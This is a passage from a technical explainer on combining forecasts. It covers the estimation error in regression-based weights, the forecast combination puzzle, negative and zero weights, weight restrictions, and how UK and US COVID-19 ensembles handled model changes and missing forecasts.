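Multiplying by var(d) cancels out the difference between the forecasts and leaves $V^*/n$. When two models forecast nearly the same thing, the regression estimates the weight badly, but the weight makes little difference to the combined forecast.

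Each further free weight adds the same cost. With K models and weights that sum to one, K − 1 weights are free, and the expected squared error of the regression-based ensemble is about

$$V^*\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{n}\right)$$

Estimating the weights improves on equal weighting only if (K − 1)/n is smaller than the relative gain from optimal weights. In the example, that gain is 1.21/85.45 = 0.0142, so the break-even point is 2/0.0142, or about 140 days. For the near-duplicates D, E and F, the possible gain is larger, so the break-even point is only about 90 days.

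Inverse-score weights are much cheaper to estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the three scores adds only about 3.4/n to the expected squared error, while estimating the regression weights adds 171/n. One reason is that the shared shock raises or lowers all three scores together, so it has little effect on their ratios. The expected squared errors compare as follows:

| Training days | Regression-based weights | Inverse-score weights | Equal weights |
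|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| 60 | 88.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| 140 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| 365 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| 1,000 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 86.7 |

With a month of data, the regression does worse than model A alone, which has an error of 90. It beats the inverse-score weights only after about 210 days. After a thousand days, it beats the mean by only 1.2%.

Adding models makes regression less competitive with the mean, because estimating more weights adds error while the gain from optimal weights usually shrinks. Suppose there are 99 models, 33 each with own variances of 10, 20 and 30. The mean has an expected squared error of 80.20 and the optimum 80.17, so regression would need some 214,000 days of data, or nearly 600 years, for the gain to offset the error from estimating 98 free weights. Elliott and Liao prove more generally that the mean and the optimal weights reach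 the same error as the number of models grows, provided that no common factor dominates the models' own errors. This condition fails when a growing number of the models are near-duplicates.

These figures are best cases for regression because they assume that the training days are independent and the covariances stay the same. If forecast errors persist from day to day, 140 days hold less information than 140 independent observations. If the optimal weights drift, a regression estimates roughly their average over the training window, which may not suit tomorrow's forecast. Halving the window to follow the drift would double the error added by estimating the weights.

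### How large the gains are in practice

In a simulation by Elliott, the advantage of estimated weights over the mean shrank and then reversed as the unpredictable part of the errors grew. He generated errors for three models whose optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. He estimated the weights from the first 40 observations and updated them with each new observation as he forecast the next 40. When the unpredictable part had a standard deviation of 1, the mean's squared error was 26% higher than that of the estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 3 it was 1.9% higher, at 4 it was 0.4% lower, and at 7 it was 2.5% lower.

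The formula for the loss from estimating weights explains the crossing point. At a standard deviation of 4, the true optimal weights would beat the mean by 3.3%, but estimating two free weights from 40 to 79 observations loses about 3.5% on average. The estimated weights averaged close to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 throughout. A statistical test still rejected equal optimal weights in 36% of the runs at a standard deviation of 4, so a rejection doesn't show that estimating the weights will improve the forecast.

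Elliott and Liao used forecasts of economic growth from 1968 to 2019 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common. The mean did better than regression-based weights in about half the groups on data not used to fit the weights. The forecasters tended to have similar error variances and strongly positive correlations, which leaves little room for unequal weights to improve on the mean.

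They then drew random correlation matrices with those features, keeping only those whose optimal weights were not negative. For seven forecasters, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the 6% lost by estimating the weights from 100 observations, and about 90% were smaller than the 3% lost with 200. In these simulations the unpredictable part had the same variance as each forecaster's own error. In the A, B and C example its variance is four times the average variance of the forecasters' own errors, so the possible gain is even smaller.

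Feng and colleagues forecast the return on US stocks in excess of the return on Treasury bills, a target that is notoriously hard to predict. They combined forecasts from 13 predictors, using a mixture of equal weights and estimated optimal weights, and set the proportions by their performance in a second period. At a one-month horizon, the share of equal weights was usually close to 100%. It fell at longer horizons, and optimized weights did best at 12 and 24 months.

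Feng and colleagues attribute the one-month result to noise swamping the persistent signals. This fits Elliott's argument that predictability is what matters, though the result seems to contradict his expectation that the mean would be hardest to beat at long horizons, where most variables are less predictable. They also take a share near 100% as a sign that the row-sum condition nearly holds. That does not follow, because if the condition held exactly, the optimal weights would be equal and every mixture would give the same forecast. A share near 100% may only mean that the optimal weights were badly estimated.

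### Estimation error as an explanation of the puzzle

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the empirical performance of optimal weights as poor. The most common explanation is the accuracy lost to errors in estimating them, but Wang and colleagues point out that this explanation holds only if the possible gain is small enough for the loss to exceed it.

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) studied the effect of estimating weights by running simulations and reanalyzing forecasts that Stock and Watson had studied. In their clearest example, equal weights are optimal for two models, so estimating the weights can only make the combined forecast worse on average. The harm is roughly the average squared difference between the forecasts of the equal-weighted ensemble and the ensemble with estimated weights. Smith and Wallis call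 this effect "not large", but large enough to explain the puzzle. In the Stock and Watson data, they judged the equal-weighted mean's advantage too small to matter in practice. They also recommend that forecasters who estimate weights ignore the covariances between the models' errors, as inverse-score weights do.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put the argument into a general theory. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, whereas estimated weights vary with the data. For two unbiased forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an estimated weight w on the first, the expected value of the ensemble forecast is off by

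$$\operatorname{cov}(w,\, f_1 - f_2)$$

so the ensemble can be biased even though its components are not. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, this bias disappears, but the variance still rises by $\operatorname{var}(w)\operatorname{var}(f_1 - f_2)$. That is the same product that led to the cost of $V^*/n$ above. The estimated optimum can therefore be worse than the mean, or worse than a single model.

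Their own simulations suggest that the added variance matters far more than the bias, which was negligible in every case. They used 30 observations and repeated each experiment a million times. In one setting with two almost equally accurate models, the error variance was 1.032 for the mean, 1.034 for inverse-variance weights and 1.067 for estimated optimal weights. The estimated optimal weights therefore had an error variance 3.5% above the mean's, close to the 3.6% that the formula for the added variance gives with the 28 pairs of errors available. In a setting where one model was much better, the figures were 2.71, 2.32 and 2.28, in the same order. Inverse-variance weights, which ignore the covariance, still achieved most of the improvement, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice.

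Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, appear to disagree. They prove that estimating the weights adds no variability to an ensemble's performance "at first order", and that the variability comes from estimating the component models' parameters. They consider this result contrary to Claeskens and colleagues' analysis but consistent with Smith and Wallis's.

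The two results can be reconciled. "First order" refers to effects that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because the loss is flat at the optimum, a small error in the weights raises it only by the smaller amount $(K-1)V^*/n$. Claeskens and colleagues measured this second-order increase. It shrinks quickly as the record grows, but with 30 observations it can easily exceed the gain from better weights.

### Noisy comparisons and jointly fitted models

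Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers compare ensembles. Chan and Pauwels point out that mean squared error over a short test period is a noisy estimate. In their simulations with five test periods, the mean of two imperfect models beat forecasts from the true model more than 40% of the time. But such noise can favor either kind of ensemble, so it explains disagreement between individual studies better than it explains decades of results in favor of the mean.

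*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, by Frazier, Covey and colleagues, shows that the usual statistical tests make the problem worse. If an ensemble's weights are off by δ, its expected score is worse by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$, but the noise in a score averaged over $n$ observations shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The test can therefore detect only differences in weights larger than about $n^{-1/4}$, and making that threshold ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data. In one of the paper's simulations, the optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75, yet the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. For A, B and C, even a forecaster who knew the optimal weights would need about 770 test days for an even chance of a significant result (one-sided, at the 5% level).

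Low power explains why researchers so rarely find that optimized weights are significantly better, but not why the mean's measured error is often lower. Frazier and colleagues attribute the lower error to fitting in two steps, first each model on its own and then the weights. They recommend fitting everything together, so that each model's parameters suit its role in the ensemble. In their example, two stock market volatility models forecast daily S&P 500 returns. The average log score (here, higher is better) was 3.348 with equal weights, 3.346 with weights fitted in a second step and 3.360 with joint fitting.

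The improvement is statistically clear, but joint fitting changes the component models as well as the weights. The comparison does not include an equally weighted ensemble of jointly fitted models, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights. Forecasting hub organizers also cannot use joint fitting, because they receive finished forecasts from independent teams and cannot refit the teams' models.

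### Different goals for combining

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error matters but argue that researchers often choose a method for the wrong goal. Sometimes one model is about as good as any combination could be, and the sensible goal is to match that model without knowing in advance which one it is. They call this "combining for adaptation". In other cases a combination can clearly beat every model, and they call the goal of doing so "combining for improvement".

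Finding the best combination of models involves more estimation error than matching the best single model. In theory, the error in matching the best model grows with the logarithm of the number of models, K, which rises only from 1.1 to 4.0 as K goes from 3 to 53. The error in finding the best combination grows almost in proportion to K when the record is long.

They illustrate the difference with two simulations. In the first, one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is a constant. An exponential weighting method designed to find the best model did about as well as the mean or better, whereas regression did worse than the mean when the predictable signal was weak. In the second, each forecast uses one of two independent predictors that matter equally. The mean beat the exponential method because that method is designed to find the best single model, and neither model was good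 enough alone. Regression beat both when the signal was strong.

The usual definition of optimal weights requires them to sum to one, which rules out the best combination in the second simulation. Each forecast captures a different part of the outcome, so the best combination adds the two, with a weight of one for each. The mean halves both parts and is optimal only among weights that sum to one. The regression in this simulation did not have that restriction.

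Qian and colleagues give further reasons why published comparisons may favor the mean. Researchers and professional forecasters usually discard poor models before combining, so the remaining models should get similar weights. Abrupt changes in the process being forecast can make old data misleading for estimating weights. And it is surprising when a simple method beats a sophisticated one, so such results may be more likely to be published.

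They also dispute the mean's reputation for robustness. When they added an exact copy of one forecast to the second simulation, the mean became less accurate because the copied model then had two thirds of the weight. The exponential method performed almost exactly as before.

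## Why regression weights pile onto one model

Regression can put all the weight on one model and none on others that are almost as accurate. This happens most easily when the models' errors are highly correlated. The optimal weights can then be very unequal, and weights fitted to a short record vary so much that one model can receive all the weight by chance.

### Forms of regression

The loosest common form is least squares with an intercept, which Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984:

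$$y_t = a + b_1 f_{1,t} + \dots + b_K f_{K,t} + \text{error}$$

The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. This lets the regression correct a bias that all the models share, which no score-based ensemble can do. If models A, B and C all forecast 20 patients too few every day, any weighted average of them is also 20 too low, but the regression can add an intercept of 20. If they all forecast 10% too few, coefficients that sum to 1.11 correct the shortfall.

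The same freedom can make forecasts worse when the outcome leaves its usual range. Suppose the coefficients sum to 0.95 and the intercept is 25. When admissions are near 500, the intercept offsets the 5% shortfall from the coefficients. But if admissions surge to 1,000 and all three models forecast that perfectly, the ensemble forecasts only 975.

Requiring the coefficients to sum to one, with no intercept, prevents this. The regression then estimates Bates and Granger's optimal weights. It cannot correct a bias that is identical in every model, but it can correct biases that differ between models, because weights can still be negative. If A is always 10 patients too low and B always 20 too low, weights of 2 and −1 remove the bias. Clemen (1986) answered Granger and Ramanathan in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, arguing that restrictions can make forecasts more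 efficient, and found small gains for forecasts of gross national product.

The strictest form also rules out negative weights. Its forecast, like that of a score-based ensemble, always lies between the lowest and highest component forecasts, so it cannot correct a shared bias. Its only advantage over score-based weights is that it accounts for correlations between the models' errors.

Two further forms produce probability forecasts. Quantile regression averaging fits a separate regression at each quantile level:

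$$y_q = b_1 f_{1,q} + \dots + b_K f_{K,q}$$

Here $f_{i,q}$ is model i's forecast of quantile q, and the coefficients minimize the quantile score over the training window. If every model's 0.9 quantile is too low, coefficients that sum to more than one can raise the ensemble's 0.9 quantile. But the method needs many coefficients, such as 69 for three models at the 23 quantile levels of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

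Ensemble model output statistics, a method from weather forecasting, fits a single normal distribution:

$$y \sim N\left(a + b_1 f_1 + \dots + b_K f_K,\; c + dS^2\right)$$

$S^2$ is the variance of the component forecasts, and c and d cannot be negative. The fit minimizes the continuous ranked probability score. This method can correct the forecast's width as well as its center. Today's forecasts of 498, 501 and 507 have a variance of only 14, while the ensemble's squared error averages about 86. If the models' disagreement is unrelated to the size of their errors, the fit will set c near 86 and d near zero.

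Bowman and colleagues used both methods for UK COVID-19 forecasts in spring 2020. For occupied intensive care beds in Scotland, all the models' past forecasts were highly biased, and both methods corrected the bias. They caution that the correction is only desirable if the data are accurate. If hospitals under-report, a regression will lower accurate forecasts to match counts that are too low.

### When the weaker model's optimal weight is zero

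Even a forecaster with unlimited data may have reason to leave out a good model. If two models' errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$ and correlation ρ, the formula for the weaker model's optimal weight has numerator $\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and a positive denominator, so the weight has the same sign as the numerator. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, point out that the weight is zero when ρ equals $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ and negative when ρ is higher.

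Models A and B have mean squared errors of 90 and 100, so the threshold is $\sqrt{90/100}$, or 0.949. Their actual error correlation in the invented example is 0.84, which gives B a third of the weight in a two-model ensemble. The table shows the effect of changing only the correlation:

| Error correlation | Optimal weight of A | Optimal weight of B | Error with optimal weights | Error of the mean |
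|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| 0.97 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 89.3 | 93.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.81 | −1.81 | 82.9 | 94.5 |

A is better than B by the same margin in every row. A gets just over half the weight when the errors are uncorrelated and all of it when their correlation is 0.949. The more correlated the errors are, the smaller the gap in skill needed to give the better model all the weight. At a correlation of 0.95, the weaker model gets no weight if its mean squared error is 11% higher. At 0.99, a gap of 2% is enough. Dudley and Eisenberg found many pairs of COVID-19 models with correlations above 0.95.

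At the threshold, B's error equals A's error plus unrelated noise, so B's forecast adds no information to A's. Above the threshold, B becomes useful again. Its errors usually have the same sign as A's but are larger, so the gap between the two forecasts indicates which way A is wrong. For example, if A forecasts 498 with a weight of 1.34 and B forecasts 501 with a weight of −0.34, the ensemble forecast is 497, below A's forecast because B's is above it.

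With more models, several can get negative weights at once. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose error variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The optimal weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. If weights can't be negative, the best choice is to give the first forecast all the weight.

Negative weights can also arise when a forecaster can predict part of the models' errors, for instance because both models have been too low for weeks. Radchenko and colleagues consider this case as well as high correlation. Suppose the forecaster expects one model to be 30 patients too low and the other 10 too low, and the remaining errors are uncorrelated with a variance of 100 each. The best weights are then −0.17 for the first model and 1.17 for the second. A shared bias can therefore push a regression toward a single model even if the models' errors are otherwise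 unrelated.

Professional economic forecasters come close to the conditions in the lower half of the table. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared forecasts of US economic growth since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common correlations were close to one. Most pairs also had similar error variances.

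The optimal weights are also most sensitive to small differences in error when the variances are similar and the correlation is near one. With a correlation of 0.97, A's optimal weight is 1.34 if its mean squared error is 90 and the other model's is 100, 0.5 if both are 95, and −0.34 if A's is 100 and the other's is 90. A forecaster with 20 days of data can't tell these cases apart, because the measured mean squared errors of two equally good models with that correlation will typically differ by about 11% through chance alone.

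### Why fitted weights are so uncertain

Forecasts of the same target rise and fall together because they all follow the target. Statisticians call this collinearity. It makes regression coefficients hard to estimate, since the data contain few occasions on which one forecast moved and the other did not. For a regression with an intercept and two forecasts, Radchenko and colleagues give the variance of the first coefficient as

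$$\operatorname{var}(\hat b_1) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}\cdot\frac{V}{\operatorname{var}(f_1)}$$

where n is the number of training periods, V the variance of the combined forecast's error and r the correlation between the two forecasts themselves, as opposed to their errors. Suppose that the predictable part of daily admissions has a standard deviation of 40 patients. The forecasts of A and B then have a correlation of 0.99, and the middle factor is 54. Each coefficient has 54 times the variance it would have if the forecasts were uncorrelated.

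The two coefficients' estimation errors have a correlation of −r, so they nearly offset each other. With 20 training days, the sum of the coefficients has a standard error of only 0.05, but A's coefficient has a standard error of 0.38. The data are therefore enough to estimate the models' combined weight precisely, but they provide very little information about how to divide it. Moving 0.3 of the weight from B to A typically changes the ensemble forecast by less than two patients, which is hard to detect when the forecast is usually off by about nine.

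For the same reason, requiring the weights to sum to one barely reduces the uncertainty in the individual weights. The data already determine the sum well, so the standard error of A's weight stays at 0.38.

With all three models and 20 training days, the optimal weights and the standard errors of the fitted ones are:

| Model | Optimal weight | Standard error of the fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
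| A | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.34 |

A fitted weight for A anywhere from 0.10 to 0.99 is within one standard error of the optimum. In about 30% of such windows, the regression gives C more weight than A, although the variance of C's own error is three times as large as A's. Inverse-score weights from the same 20 days are centred on less suitable values (0.37, 0.33 and 0.30), but their standard errors are only about 0.05.

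A large fitted weight is therefore weak evidence that a model is much better than the others. Suppose that A, B and C were equally good, each with an own error variance of 20, so that the optimal weights were one third each. With 20 training days, the largest fitted weight would exceed 0.55 about three quarters of the time, and a forecaster who saw it might wrongly conclude that one model was better than the other two.

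Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that estimates of the error covariance matrix can be quite unstable without a large dataset, particularly when the errors are highly correlated, as they often are in economics. In their 1992 paper, *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, they called this instability an important reason why weights that account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly. In Elliott's survey data, the mean beat fitted weights on later forecasts in more than half of 9,015 groups of three forecasters, some with as few as 15 forecasts in common.

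Neural networks are an extreme case because a researcher can produce any number of near-copies. In *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, Merz and Pazzani trained sets of 10 and 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values. On a dataset about computer processors, the plain average had a test error of 38.6 with either 10 or 50 networks. Regression weights that summed to one gave an error of 46.6 with 10 networks and 227.5 with 50. They computed the weights on the same cases they had used to train the networks, which probably made the overfitting worse.

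On the study's other two datasets, however, the same kind of regression with 50 networks reduced the error, from 2.77 to 2.57 on housing data and from 1.04 to 0.86 on body fat data. So even nearly identical networks can differ in ways that a regression can use. When the weights didn't have to sum to one, the errors were 6.44 and 3.09. Computer rounding may explain some of this increase, because an unrestricted regression on the networks' principal components, which should give much the same answer, had errors of only 2.57 and 0.85.

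### How negative weights become zeros

In the three-model example, about 60% of the regressions fitted to 20 days would give at least one model a negative weight. Many forecasters find negative weights hard to justify and rule them out. Whenever the unrestricted regression gives a model a negative weight, the restricted one gives at least one model a weight of zero. A, B and C all have positive optimal weights, so these zeros all come from estimation error. With a year of data, the standard errors fall to 0.10 or less and zeros appear only about 1% of the time.

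The effect is strongest for near-copies. If two models are equally good, their optimal weights are one half each, and the standard error of the fitted weight is

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{n(1-\rho)}}$$

Whenever the fitted weight falls below zero or above one, the non-negativity rule gives one model everything. Assuming independent training days and normally distributed estimates, that happens this often:

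| Error correlation | Standard error, 20 days | One model gets all the weight, 20 days | One model gets all the weight, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 47% | 11% |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | 58% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | 75% | 48% |

When two equally good models have a correlation of 0.99, the regression has about an even chance of putting all the weight on one of them, even with 100 days of data. Either model is equally likely to be chosen, and a different window of data may reverse the choice. While conditions stay the same, the choice hardly affects accuracy, because the two forecasts are nearly identical.

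The non-negativity rule can still improve the forecast. Radchenko and colleagues explain that raising negative estimates to zero biases the weights upward but reduces their variance, and that the ensemble improves if the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. They also cite a result from portfolio theory that ruling out negative weights is equivalent to fitting unrestricted weights with some of the estimated variances and covariances reduced. A model with a weight of zero had high estimated covariances with the others, possibly by chance.

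*Forecast averaging example* (Raviv, 2015) shows such an improvement on simulated data. Raviv combined a linear regression, a random forest and boosting (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the last), starting with 30 observations and refitting the weights as new ones arrived. Multiplied by 100, the mean squared error was 1.31 for the plain average and 1.23 for least squares with an intercept. It was 1.20 for weights that had to be non-negative and sum to one, close to the 1.18 of boosting, the best single model. Raviv mentions only the sum-to-one condition when explaining the result, but the code also rules out negative weights, and that is probably what steadied them. This was a single simulation, and the linear model's error was nearly twice that of boosting, so there was a large difference in skill that the regression could detect.

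### What each restriction does to the forecast

*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* derives the effects of each restriction on the weights. A restriction cannot improve the fit to the training data. Least squares with an intercept therefore fits at least as well as the restricted forms, and weights that must be non-negative and sum to one fit no better than the looser forms.

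The paper separates bias from variance in predictions for new data. It assumes that the expected outcome is an intercept plus a fixed combination of the forecasts. If that intercept is not zero, only the regression with an intercept is unbiased. If it is zero, bias generally grows as the restrictions on the regression tighten, although this result relies on an approximation. Variance falls as the restrictions tighten. It is highest for the regression with an intercept, lower without one, and lowest when the weights must sum to one.

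The non-negative forms have no closed formula, so the paper derives upper limits on their expected squared error. When weights can be negative, they can also be arbitrarily large, and that error has no upper limit. If each weight only has to lie between zero and one, the limit grows with the number of models, but it doesn't if the weights must also sum to one. These worst-case limits show that the strictest form protects best against very large errors, but not that it is usually the most accurate.

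The paper also proves when the weights are unique and when they contain zeros. Regression weights are unique if no forecast is an exact combination of the others. If two forecasts are identical, any split of their combined weight gives the same ensemble forecast. Regressions that allow negative weights almost never produce a weight of exactly zero, because the best fit would have to land there by chance. Regressions that require non-negative weights produce zeros whenever the best fit without that restriction would include a negative weight. Score-based weights are normally all positive.

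Regression also gives models zero weight when records are long, as simulations with 10,000 observations in the same paper show. In the settings with normally distributed predictors, the regression with non-negative weights that sum to one gave zero weight to 40% to 45% of the models when each used separate predictors, and to 61% to 89% when they shared predictors. Sampling error can explain little of this with so many observations. Most of those zeros reflect real overlap between the models, like B's optimal weight of zero at a correlation of 0.949.

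The forecast errors in these simulations show both the benefit and the cost of restrictions:

| Restriction on the weights | Error with separate, normally distributed predictors | Error with shared predictors that have extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 483 |
| Sum to one | 1.06 | 397 |
| Between zero and one | 1.02 | 22.6 |
| Between zero and one, and sum to one | 6.18 | 28.7 |

Ruling out negative weights prevented the very large errors in the last column without increasing the error in the other. Adding the sum-to-one condition made the error six times as large when the predictors were separate. In that case, as in Qian and colleagues' second simulation, the best ensemble adds the forecasts instead of averaging them. Models at a forecasting hub each forecast the whole outcome, so the sum-to-one condition should increase the error much less for them.

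## What it costs to rest an ensemble on one model

An ensemble that relies on its best model loses little accuracy while that model stays good, but a lot if the model gets worse. In the invented example, putting all the weight on A gives an expected squared error of 90, compared with 86.67 for the plain mean. Suppose that A's team then rewrites part of the model, and the variance of its own error rises from 10 to 100. If the forecaster leaves the weights alone, the errors change as follows:

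| Weights | A's weight | Error before the change | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1.00 | 90.0 | 180.0 |
| Optimal before the change | 0.55 | 85.5 | 112.2 |
| Inverse-score | 0.37 | 86.3 | 98.4 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 86.7 | 96.7 |

The increase is 90 times the square of A's weight. The formerly optimal weights give A 1.6 times an equal share, so they produce an increase 2.7 times as large as equal weights do.

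Compared with the mean, those weights gain 1.2 on an ordinary day and lose 15.6 on a day when A is in its worse state. So they do worse on average if A is in that state more than about 7% of the time, or 26 days a year. For inverse-score weights, the threshold is about 18%.

### The UK's COVID-19 ensembles

Models changed constantly in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The UK government received forecasts from members of its Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, and Bowman and colleagues compared ways of combining those forecasts. *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic*, a parallel evaluation of the same effort by Funk, Abbott and colleagues, describes 11 models from six institutions. One was purely statistical, one was a hybrid, and the rest simulated how the disease spreads. Teams had hurriedly adapted some of them from other uses.

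The first version of Bowman and colleagues' study, from June 2020, covers forecasts delivered on four dates between May 1 and May 11. The forecasts are for daily deaths, new hospital patients, occupied hospital beds and occupied intensive care beds in the four UK nations and seven English regions.

The equal-weighted and score-weighted ensembles both mixed the models' probability distributions. The score-based weights came from the reciprocals of the models' quantile scores over 20 days, with each day counting 10% less than the day after it. The other two ensembles used quantile regression averaging (QRA) and ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). Bowman and colleagues simplified both methods by giving QRA one coefficient per model for all quantiles and leaving out the intercept in EMOS. The coefficients could not be negative, but they did not have to sum to one.

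The table gives the interval score (lower is better), averaged over the median and the 50% and 90% intervals and then over the nations and regions.

| Target | Equal weights | Score-based weights | QRA | EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 58 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| New hospital patients | 119 | 109 | 85 | 74 |
| Occupied hospital beds | 541 | 488 | 630 | 1,183 |
| Occupied intensive care beds | 192 | 190 | 106 | 126 |

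The score-weighted ensemble beat the equal-weighted one on every target, by between 1% and 14%. The regressions' results varied far more. EMOS had the best score for new patients, 38% lower than the equal-weighted ensemble's, but its score for occupied beds was more than twice the equal-weighted ensemble's. QRA's score was almost 50% lower than the equal-weighted ensemble's for intensive care beds but 16% higher for hospital beds.

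Four deliveries in 11 days cover only one short stretch of the epidemic, so the rankings are uncertain. In the next delivery that Bowman and colleagues report, on May 18, EMOS fell from first to last for new patients and rose from last to second for occupied beds. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the weights, because QRA averages quantiles while the first two ensembles mix distributions.

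### How one model's jump spoiled the forecast

The regressions did badly when a team changed its model's structure or parameters between deliveries, making the new forecasts discontinuous with the old ones. The forecaster then had to apply coefficients estimated from the old version to the new one.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with QRA's forecast of occupied hospital beds in North West England from May 14. The forecast from the model with the largest coefficient had jumped to a different level, and the ensemble's bias increased. For example, if a model has a coefficient of 0.8 and its new version forecasts 50 fewer patients than the old one for the same day, the ensemble forecast drops by 40. In an equally weighted ensemble of three models, it would drop by about 17.

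Even an improvement to a model can make the ensemble less accurate. Suppose that A has been forecasting 25% too many patients, and the ensemble's regression relies entirely on A, multiplying its forecasts by 0.8 to compensate. If A's team fixes the fault and A correctly forecasts 500 patients, the ensemble will forecast 400.

Bowman and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that the old version of a model has usually already forecast the first day of the new forecast window. They shift the model's whole new forecast up or down until its median for that day matches the old forecast's median, then apply the coefficients. In the example, the old version of A would have forecast 625, so they would add 125 to the new forecast of 500. Multiplying the result by 0.8 gives the correct 500.

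This shifted QRA greatly reduced the bias in the North West forecast. For the May 18 delivery, it scored 66.5 for new patients, against 116.3 for plain QRA and 103.0 for score-based weights. For intensive care beds, the scores were 53.9, 103.4 and 159.7, in the same order. But plain QRA did better for deaths, scoring 49.4 against 58.4 for the shifted version. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the shift helps less when the training forecasts come from several deliveries of a volatile model, and they had not settled how large it should be in such cases. The shift can also remove useful information. If A's forecast is lower only because the latest data show that admissions are falling, the shift moves it back up and loses that information.

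### When the regressions won

The regressions did best when they could correct a bias that all the models shared, as with intensive care beds in Scotland. This may explain much of the pattern in the May results, because Funk and colleagues found that the combined forecasts overestimated intensive care beds and new hospital patients, the two targets on which the regressions had their largest advantage. The forecasts of deaths and total occupied beds were much less biased.

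Bowman and colleagues later revised their study for *Statistical Methods in Medical Research*, which accepted it in October 2021, with Silk as first author. The new version uses nine models, three targets and four deliveries from June 23 to July 14, 2020. It reports median scores, on a different scale from the earlier averages:

| Target | Equal weights | Score-based weights | QRA | EMOS | Shifted QRA |
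|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.82 | 1.86 |
| Occupied hospital beds | 27.6 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Occupied intensive care beds | 4.07 | 3.80 | 3.68 | 2.62 | 2.23 |

Score-based and equal weights again gave similar results, although the gap for hospital beds was 11%. QRA now had the best score for hospital beds, where it had done worse than equal weights in May. The regressions look better overall in this table partly because it uses median scores, which hardly change however bad the worst forecasts are. Bowman and colleagues chose the median because some scores were extreme. They still found cases in which QRA and EMOS did much worse than the other ensembles, again after jumps in the models' forecasts, and those cases would also matter to a health service that must plan for every week.

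### Missing and new models

A dominant model's forecast can also fail to arrive. Forecasters commonly set the missing model's weight to zero and scale up the other weights so that they sum to one. This shifts the ensemble forecast by the missing model's original weight times the gap between its forecast and the weighted average of the rest. In the example, A forecasts 498 patients, and B and C average 504. Losing A shifts the ensemble forecast by 2 patients if the weights are equal, but by 5.4 if they are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, even though nothing has changed in the hospitals. If A had all the weight, there would be no forecast to publish.

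Scaling up the remaining weights can also distribute them badly. The near-duplicates D and E from the earlier example have optimal weights of 0.26 each, and F has 0.48. If E is missing, scaling raises D to 0.35 and F to 0.65. But D and F are equally accurate, so each should now get one half. Giving all of E's weight to D would result in 0.52 for D and 0.48 for F, which is almost right.

In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) propose a method that reassigns weight in much this way. It estimates what each absent forecaster would have said, based on the forecasters who responded and on how closely their views have tended to move together. It also widens the combined forecast to allow for the missing information.

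They tested the method on inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which more than half of the participants do not respond regularly. Over 57 quarters, the method's root mean squared error was 8% lower than that of equal weights. Inverse-score weights, based on mean squared errors in a rolling window, did 13% worse than equal weights, and repeating each absent forecaster's last forecast did 3% worse. Most of the method's advantage came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed.

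*Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combines computer models with human judgment, compares simpler ways to handle missing forecasts. The strictest rule excludes any model that has ever missed a forecast. A second keeps every model that answered the current survey, and a third fills in missing forecasts using the other models' forecasts of the same target. The strictest rule could remove the best model because of one missed week. Filling in a forecast keeps the model in the ensemble but adds no independent information.

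In June 2021, a model called LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Ray and colleagues had been giving it a high weight in their score-weighted ensemble for cases, which had performed well for months. The ensemble then shifted that weight to another model, Karlen-pypm, whose case forecasts were less stable.

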